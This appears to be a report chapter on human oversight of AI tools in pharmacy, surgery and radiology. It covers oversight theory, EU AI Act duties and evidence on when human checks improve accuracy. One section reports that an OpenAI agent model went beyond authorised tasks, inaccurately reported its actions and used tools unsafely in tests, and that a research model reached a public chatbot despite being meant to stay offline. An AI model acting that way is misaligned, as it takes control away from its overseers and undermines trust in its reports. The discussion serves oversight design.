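The pharmacist has causal power if her actions can change what happens to the patient. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. If the dispensary packs the tablets before she answers, her reject button is a pseudo-option, no matter how long she spends reviewing the record.

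Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose the right action. She must know what the software is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if she rejected a proposal, though she can be ignorant of much else. At 40 proposals an hour, she has this knowledge for the 15 she checks.

Self-control means that the pharmacist can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The pharmacist's mind may also wander after two hours of faultless proposals, even at a slower pace.

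She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk to patients while giving other interests their due weight. Her employer can weaken this condition without meaning to, for example by paying her for each prescription she clears. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can also weaken it. A reviewer who must file a report after each override, and who doubts that she could justify it, may let a bad output through.

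Sterz and colleagues take moral responsibility to require the first three conditions, so they summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, a pharmacist who could neither check the other 25 proposals nor slow the queue is not morally responsible for the errors in them, even if she is to blame under her employer's rules. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This is evidence about how the overseers felt, but it does not settle how responsible they were.

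Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because different tasks call for different amounts of knowledge and power. They also say that oversight can be more or less effective, but decline to say how effective is enough. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding problems in a job than for certifying that it is safe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies them to designing oversight work, and suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely. For the pharmacist, that could mean fewer hours at the screen or a chance to hear what happened to the patients whose doses she changed.

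### Meaningful human control

Another set of conditions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners have asked what makes human control over them "meaningful". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions in 2018. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on their work.

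The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not humidity. The pharmacy could test for tracking by changing one fact at a time. The proposed dose of a drug that the kidneys clear should fall if the patient's kidney function falls, but stay the same if only the patient's postcode changes.

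The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. This person need not be the user, so a well-informed designer could satisfy the condition while the pharmacist approves proposals by reflex. Meaningful human control in this sense is therefore compatible with chauffeur use, and a hospital that has established it still doesn't know whether its reviewers can catch an error.

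Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work with:

- The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it is able to do. The pharmacy software may be able to refuse a painkiller, but the service could decide that only a person who has spoken to the patient should do so.
- People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. The pharmacist should not be assuming that the software checks for drug interactions if its makers expect her to do it.
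- Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Each action of the system can be linked to human decisions. People who make such decisions know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators can later find out who decided what.

The pharmacy's problem is clearest under the third property. The pharmacist has responsibility and authority for 40 proposals an hour but the ability to judge only 15. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

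Chauffeur use can count as control under a much broader definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. On this definition, a passenger with a good chauffeur controls where she goes even if she can't drive. Control also exists at several levels, so the pharmacy service might not control single doses but still control its overall error rate, by measuring it and withdrawing the software if it rises.

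However, Chin and colleagues' definition requires a high degree of reliability. Someone or something has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with any obstacles. A passenger can leave all this to the chauffeur as long as he does it well. If he starts doing it badly, she needs to notice and have another way home.

### A robot too fast to correct

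Some tools act too quickly or too finely for a person to correct them during the work. *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, distinguishes three levels of user control over medical devices. Under direct control, the device performs a task and waits for the user. Under supervisory control, it acts on its own while the user watches and can intervene. Under no control, the user cannot intervene in time. One device may use all three for different functions. For a machine-learning robot that operates on the eye, the chapter suggests that removing human control may be safer than giving a person immediate control.

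Suppose the robot's instrument moves at 2 millimetres a second and the surgeon needs a quarter of a second to react. The tip travels half a millimetre, about twice the thickness of the retina, before she can stop it. Her stop button may give her effective control if the patient starts to wake up, but it gives her only nominal control over a slip of the instrument. Paying closer attention would not help, because she would be too late even if she noticed the slip at once.

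The surgeon can still control the robot before the operation. She decides whether the patient is suitable, marks where the robot may work, and sets a maximum depth and force. She can also decide what will make the robot stop and what it should do then, since an instrument that freezes inside a moving eye could do more damage than one that withdraws. She has time to think about these choices, and a depth limit built into the machine works even when she is tired. RAPS recommends continuous oversight and periodic review of results after the operation, for individual patients and for groups.

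Limits set beforehand protect only against harms that someone foresaw, and review afterward comes too late for the first patient who is hurt. Review may also miss rare harms for years. If the robot causes a serious injury in 1 operation out of 500 and the surgeon performs 100 a year, she will see about one such injury every five years, and she could easily take it for bad luck. Hospitals would have to pool their results to notice a pattern.

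The surgeon acts as an operator when she sets the robot's limits and reviews the result, but while it cuts, she relies on it as a passenger relies on a chauffeur. A rule requiring her to guide every movement by hand would nominally give her more control over each cut, but it might well result in a worse operation for the patient.

### An agent that exceeds its scope

Limits set beforehand are useful only if the tool stays within them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for long tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also failed to report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that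 the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates, so the size of the problem is unclear.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found related behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated tests in which the model sometimes took actions that its own reasoning had identified as out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

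Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to stop short when a task became difficult, but that persistence can also lead an agent to exceed its limits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes immediate reasons, such as the intention to send this draft, from more distant ones, such as the purpose the draft serves, and warns that a system can follow the immediate reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones. An agent that exceeds its scope may do the reverse, pursuing the user's overall goal while disregarding the limits on how to reach it.

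Replacing the pharmacy's software with an agent that could also write to patients and book blood tests would affect several points of control. The pharmacist might instruct the agent never to change a dose, but that would protect patients only as far as the agent complied. It would be safer to give the agent's account no access to the dose field. She also could not rely on the agent's own summary of its work, and would need a log recorded by separate software. She could not simply require the agent to ask permission for every step, because if it asked 40 times an hour, she would again have only 90 seconds for each request.

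Interrupting an agent can also take longer than people expect. Mint describes a separate incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A pharmacy agent could alter a hundred prescriptions during a similar delay.

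OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which mentions no new release date. By shelving the model, OpenAI used the first point of control, which is deciding whether to use the tool at all. That decision does not depend on the agent's cooperation. A hospital or law firm can make the same decision about an agent, but usually with much less evidence than the developer has.

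### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these conditions legal duties. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The Act's term "operator" can mislead because it includes some parties that never use the tool. It covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

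Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, the courts and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
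- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data under their control are relevant to the system's purpose.

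If the pharmacy software counted as high-risk, its provider could meet much of Article 14 with a working reject button and a clear manual. The deployer would be responsible for the 90 seconds. "Support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what effective oversight means. They also criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete demands, such as the stop button, with vague ones, and for not mentioning the system's inputs. The eye robot would probably not fail Article 14 merely because nobody can correct it mid-cut, since the duties are subject to proportionality. But its designers would have to work out what a safe state is for an instrument inside an eye.

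Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Models already on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which for providers lasts until the design changes significantly.

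Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers all AI systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The Omnibus cites the burden on smaller companies as the reason for the change. A pharmacy service could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if one of its pharmacists learned little.

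The Omnibus may also narrow Article 14 for some products. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it may limit the Act's design requirements in those cases. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to choose and support competent overseers. Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to aircraft systems under EU aviation law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules.

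## When a professional's check improves the result and when the tool should decide alone

A pharmacist with enough time and a working reject button has effective control over her software, but she can still use that control badly. If most of the proposals she rejects are right, patients would do better without her check. She also needs judgement over the tool, the ability to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. The more accurate the tool, the better she must be at this before her check improves the result.

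### How good a check has to be

Suppose that the software's proposals are right with probability *a*. The pharmacist overrides a share *r* of the wrong proposals, and her replacement is correct a share *c* of the time. She also overrides a share *f* of the right proposals. These are false overrides, and the calculation assumes that each one turns a right answer into a wrong one. The final answer is then right if she leaves a right proposal alone, or if she overrides a wrong one and replaces it correctly:

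joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*rc*

Without her, the accuracy is simply *a*. Her check therefore helps only if

(1 − *a*)*rc* > *af*

The left side is the share of all proposals that she repairs, and the right side is the share she spoils. The table applies this to a pharmacist who overrides half of the wrong proposals (*r* = 0.5) and correctly replaces four in five of those (*c* = 0.8).

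| Accuracy of the software alone | Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Errors she repairs | Share of right proposals she must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | about 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | about 0.4% |

If the professional overturns 3 per cent of the correct proposals, her check still raises the accuracy of the weakest software from 80 to 85.6 per cent. The same check lowers the accuracy of the middle one from 95 to about 94.2 per cent and that of the best one from 99 to 96.4 per cent.

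Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − *a*)*f* gives *rc*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). At 95 per cent accuracy, the software is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong proposal as to spoil a right one. At 99 per cent, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

Some of the assumptions are a little harsh. If the software only answers yes or no, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, so *c* is 1 and the limit at 95 per cent accuracy rises to about 2.6 per cent. A false override may also do no damage where two doses are equally acceptable. The values of *r* and *f* are unlikely to stay fixed, since people check less as they come to trust a tool.

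A pharmacy service can test whether its reviewers improve results by following up only the cases where they overrode the tool. The gain from checking is the number of overrides that corrected an error minus the number that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If 30 of the last 100 overrides corrected an error, 50 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 20 replaced one error with another, checking led to 20 more errors than the tool would have made alone. The test is difficult because someone has to establish the right answer independently for each override.

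### Counting harm instead of errors

Some errors do more harm than others, so counting them can mislead. Let *L* be the average harm of the errors the pharmacist repairs and *M* the average harm of a false override. The check reduces total harm if (1 − *a*)*rcL* > *afM*.

Suppose a pharmacist checks software that is right 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 proposals, she corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 198 of the right proposals, or 2 per cent. Her check increases the number of errors, but it reduces the total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about five times as harmful as the ones she causes. The 40 errors may be overdoses that would have put patients in hospital, while most of the 198 wrong overrides may only make a patient wait a day for the usual tablets.

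At 4 minutes each, her 10,000 checks take 667 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each error repaired. The service might do more good if she spent those hours with patients who take ten drugs at once.

Only the errors the pharmacist would catch count towards *L*, so a manager can't justify the check by pointing to the worst mistake the software could make if she would miss it too. The service can make *M* smaller by having her put a doubtful prescription on hold and phone the doctor instead of writing a new dose herself. A false alarm then means an unnecessary phone call.

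### A tool that outperformed most radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with probabilities from an AI model called CheXpert, and the X-ray with both. CheXpert used only the image. Most of the medical conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

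CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and CheXpert's shrank by 18 per cent. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4 per cent longer. Autor and Manyika cite an earlier version of the experiment as showing that accuracy fell, but the 2026 version finds no significant average change.

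That average combines gains and losses that roughly cancel out. The radiologists did better with CheXpert when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when its probability was in the middle range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave CheXpert's evidence far too little weight, 0.26 in the best-fitting model, when the ideal weight is 1. They also treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. A radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow and then sees a probability of 40 per cent may count this as new evidence, even though it is based on the same shadow.

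The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. They had information that CheXpert lacked, and an ideal reader who combined it with CheXpert's output would have beaten 86 per cent of them. The radiologists had what they needed for a useful check but could not combine the two sources well.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case, given the probability CheXpert reported, the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 for a radiologist's time. For one common finding, CheXpert should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases but see CheXpert's output in only a few of them.

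This result was calculated from experimental data, and the experiment did not test the scheme in a hospital. The radiologists had a short introduction to CheXpert but no long period of feedback to learn how it tends to perform. Agarwal and colleagues find that many more cases would go to assisted radiologists if the radiologists combined the evidence correctly. They leave open whether their results extend to generative AI.

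About 48 per cent of radiologists did improve with CheXpert's help, though neither experience nor accuracy without the tool reliably predicted who would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up by Daniel Martin, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers a method for finding the groups of X-rays in which radiologists add information beyond what the leading models provide, so that a hospital could ask for human judgement only for those groups.

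### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

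On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, a person and tool together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, but on open-ended creative tasks they did better by 0.19. The creative result rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the tool doing the routine parts. Writing a discharge letter might fit this pattern better than making a diagnosis.

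Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the tool at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which in the terms used above means a high *r* and a low *f*.

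The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results measured the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on far fewer results. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is exploratory.

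Neither analysis is mainly about licensed professionals, and many participants were students or online workers. The comparison with the better of the person and the tool is also demanding, because it picks the higher of two noisy scores after both are known. A hospital has to choose before it knows which is better for its own patients.

### Doctors with language models

Trials have mostly found that doctors using AI do not clearly outperform the AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians improved with AI, whether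 it gave the first or the second opinion, but were still not clearly better than the AI alone. The model alone also outscored the physicians who used it in the Pakistani trial of physicians trained to use AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, with enough detail to apply the condition derived above. With the model's help, the physicians were right in 82.6 per cent of decisions. The published counts imply that the model's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those 644, so *f* was about 10.4 per cent. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong, so *rc* was about 34 per cent. With that *rc* and that level of model accuracy, checking would have improved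 the result only if *f* had been below 4.8 per cent. On these questions, always accepting the model's answer would have beaten checking it by almost 5 percentage points.

A similar calculation for the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues uses how often readers were right when the suggestions were correct and when they were misleading. A check by very experienced readers improves on a tool only if the tool is right less than 72 per cent of the time. For inexperienced readers, the limit is 49 per cent. These figures are rough, because the "AI" was simulated and readers might treat a better tool differently, and *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying them directly to practice.

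A professional who knows less than the tool can gain a great deal, mainly by following it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Such users also risk following the tool when it is wrong. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly raised their chances of a right decision, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

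### Too much trust and too little in the same person

The dermatology experiment found both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same group of physicians, although people often speak of them as traits of different people. Physicians who were wrong when the model was right failed to adopt the right answer 36 per cent of the time, and those who were right when the model was wrong gave up the right answer 35 per cent of the time.

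Over-reliance and under-reliance occur together whenever someone can't tell good outputs from bad ones. A doctor who accepts 80 per cent of a tool's outputs, more or less at random, will accept about 80 per cent of the wrong ones, which is over-reliance, and reject about 20 per cent of the right ones, which is under-reliance. If a course on automation bias persuades her to accept only 60 per cent, she will reject more wrong outputs but also more right ones. Changing her general level of trust reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, so to reduce both she needs better information about the particular case.

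Few doctors choose at random, but many rely on signs only loosely related to whether the output is right, such as fluent wording, a citation that seems to fit or their own confidence. The physicians in the dermatology experiment relied on the citations, which helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment generally gave its evidence too little weight, but still moved away from better estimates of their own when its predictions were uncertain.

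### Asking both instead of checking one

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that doctors and models can diagnose more accurately together than apart, but with a different division of work. The study used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform without seeing any model's answers. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 each listed up to five diagnoses for the same cases.

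A program then combined the lists. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and the program multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Suppose a physician and a model have equal weights. The physician lists only a blood clot in the lung, while the model lists pneumonia first and the clot second. The clot gets 1.5 points and pneumonia gets 1, so the clot ranks first.

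Four of the five models did better than the average physician, yet adding a single physician's list improved every model. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a physician had named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The physicians were often wrong too, but about different patients and in different ways.

This study is not evidence for checking. The doctors never had to decide whether to trust a model, so they could not wrongly override one. Autor and Manyika mistakenly describe it as a trial in which doctors reviewed the models' suggestions before answering. Zöller and colleagues note that the platform's cases may be more instructive than typical ones, so the benefit in ordinary practice is probably smaller. For future work, they suggest a cheaper version in which a second physician gives an opinion only if the first physician and the models disagree.

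### The case for letting the tool decide

When people can't tell which of a tool's answers are wrong, their overrides make results worse, and a rule that gives them the final say harms the people it is supposed to protect. This is the best argument for chauffeur use, and figures from the dermatology experiment support it. The physicians were about three times as likely to end up right when the model was wrong as to end up wrong when it was right. That is enough to improve a tool that is right three-quarters of the time. To improve a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, that ratio would have to be nearly six times as high.

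Better tools will probably widen this gap. As errors become rarer, reviewers pay less attention and have fewer chances to learn what errors look like, so *r* tends to fall just as the permissible *f* shrinks. People are also less likely to notice the harm from false overrides. When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, investigators can trace the harm to the tool and to her approval, but when she overrides a correct one, the patient's bad outcome may look like the natural course of the disease.

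London's argument that tested accuracy matters more than explanation supports the same conclusion. Someone who wants to keep the professional in command has to show not only that the tool makes mistakes, but also that the professional prevents more harm than she causes and that her time is better spent overseeing the tool than on other work.

But most of these experiments leave out the professional's main advantage, which is access to information the tool lacks. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same facts, so she can add only a second opinion. On a ward, she can examine the patient, phone a relative or remember that the blood sample came from the wrong arm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. The benefit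 of clinical history in the CheXpert experiment also suggests that outside information is valuable.

This suggests a working rule, though none of these experiments tested it. A professional should be more willing to override a tool when she knows a relevant fact that it lacked than when she only interprets the same evidence differently. The case for chauffeur use is therefore strongest when the tool receives all the relevant information.

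### What has to be in place first

High average accuracy alone does not justify taking the professional out of the decision. The case for doing so depends on six conditions, and it can fail if any one of them is not met.

One condition for letting a tool decide alone is a bounded task, such as landing on a suitably equipped runway or screening photographs of the retina for one disease. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts tools that developers have validated for narrow diagnostic uses with general language models, whose reliability can vary between clinical contexts. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster. On a business problem outside the model's strengths, they were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer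 than consultants without it. Someone who lets such a tool decide has to know whether each task is within its strengths.

The second is validation on local cases, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. A hospital can run the tool for some months without showing staff its outputs, then compare those outputs with the decisions staff made. It should report the results separately for each group of patients large enough to measure. Lawyers similarly sample documents to estimate how many relevant ones a search has missed.

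Third, something must detect inputs outside the operating limits before the tool acts on them. Simple rules can catch some of these, such as cases with a missing blood test, a patient under 18 or an image from an unfamiliar scanner. Unusual cases that break no rule are harder to detect, and the tool's own confidence is a poor safeguard because a model can assign very high confidence to its answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

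The fourth condition is a safe fallback for the cases the software stops. If it stops 5 per cent of 2,000 requests a day, staff must handle 100. The fallback must also be fast enough for the task. Autor and Manyika argue that automation has not delivered on its promise if an expert must stand by to prevent a catastrophe. A pharmacy can meet this condition more easily than an aircraft can, because a repeat prescription can wait until tomorrow for a pharmacist.

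Fifth, someone must monitor outcomes, including in cases that nobody complained about. Agarwal and colleagues note that doctors order follow-up tests selectively, based on what they already suspect. If a tool wrongly clears a patient, there may be no test to reveal the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of cases avoids this problem but is slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose a service handles 40,000 cases a year, reviews 1 in 50, and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. After three months, reviewers would expect to find four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a year, they would expect 16 instead of 8, and chance would probably not explain the increase.

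Finally, before the tool makes any decisions, a person or organisation must accept responsibility for them and have the power to withdraw the tool. A professional who signs outputs without being able to check them does not meet this condition. A manufacturer or hospital that is unwilling to answer for the results should not ask patients to rely on them.

### Rare disasters, shared errors and old tests

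Critics can accept all six conditions and still doubt that anyone can meet them well enough. First, they worry that a tool's average performance is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a hospital tests a tool on 3,000 representative cases and sees no disaster, it can be about 95 per cent confident that disasters happen in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. A service that handles 100,000 cases a year could still have nearly 100 disasters annually. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 cases without a disaster.

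A narrower human check can partly address this worry. Suppose the pharmacist stops only plainly absurd proposals, such as a dose ten times too high, instead of reconsidering every dose. She might then override 10 per cent of the wrong proposals but only 1 in 10,000 of the right ones. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time and she still corrects four in five of the wrong proposals she overrides, she repairs 8 errors in 10,000 proposals and spoils about 1. Her check passes the test that a more ambitious one fails. The errors she catches are likely to be among the worst, although she will miss dangerous doses that look normal.

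Shared errors are a second difficulty. When doctors work separately, one may catch what another has missed. If the hospital, the family doctor and the pharmacy all use the same model, a patient can get the same wrong answer three times and mistake the repetition for confirmation. Checking one model with another helps less than it seems to. If two models are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent if their errors are independent, but in 2.5 per cent if half of each model's errors are shared. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. On the other hand, a developer who finds a shared error can correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with a thousand doctors.

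Validation results can also go out of date after an update, a new records system or a change in the mix of patients, and the hospital may not notice. Chauffeur use makes this harder to detect because the tool gradually replaces the human decisions the hospital could compare it with. The hospital can have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output, then compare their decisions with the tool's. This works only as long as the hospital still employs people who can do the task well on their own.

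## Which skills must be kept in practice

A hospital can compare its software with unaided human decisions only if some staff still practise deciding without it, and good software leaves them few chances to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, but her argument applies wherever a person has to step in when a machine fails.

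### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When raising a reactor from 80 to 90 degrees, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots to 95, cuts the heat too far and ends up at 86. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may now control it like a beginner. The operator also can't easily tell whether temperature swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

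Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching can't replace. Operators who control a plant manually also keep a current mental picture of its state, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who takes over after an alarm has to act without that picture. Something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than average but has become less skilled through lack of practice.

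Even highly motivated people can't monitor a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour before their attention fails. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more factors, operators can't check its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires knowing how the plant should behave.

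Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also reported a concern that the people then monitoring automated systems relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would not have.

She supported several of these steps with research on operators and attention, but she did not measure how much skill people lose through automation or how fast they lose it. Her argument also doesn't apply to every failure. She recommended automatic shutdown where a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, and she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary where a failure develops within seconds. For example, practice would not help a surgeon stop an eye robot that moves faster than the surgeon can react.

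### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*Deskilling* is losing a skill because a tool now does the work. *Never-skilling* is failing to learn a skill because a tool did the work during training. *Mis-skilling* is learning a tool's errors as if they were correct.

A radiology department might use software that marks collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A consultant who found them unaided for ten years but now misses many when the software is down has been deskilled. A trainee who has always used the software and can't find a collapsed lung without it is never-skilled. If the software tends to mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, a trainee who has picked up that error and makes it confidently on her own is mis-skilled.

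The department would need a different test to find each problem. It can compare the consultant with her own past results. The never-skilled trainee has no earlier record, so the department has to compare him with people who trained without the software. The mis-skilled trainee might pass an unaided test if the department used the software's readings as the answer key. Only independent evidence, such as a CT scan of the same patient, would expose her mistake.

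*Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, provides some experimental evidence of mis-skilling. Volunteers classified images of tissue for a made-up disease with help from an AI that made a systematic error, and they kept making the same error after the AI was gone. They had no medical training that might have contradicted it.

### Accountants who lost their software

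*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the clearest cases of deskilling. An accounting firm had used software for more than a decade to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose value accountants write down year by year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer knew how to do the work properly.

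Neither the staff nor their managers recognised the loss while the software was running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute this to reinforcing loops. As people relied on the software, they paid less attention to what it did, became less able to judge its output, and so relied on it more. The case shows that good results from a person using a tool are no evidence that the person could manage without it, though a study of one firm can't show how common the problem is.

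### Colonoscopy with and without AI

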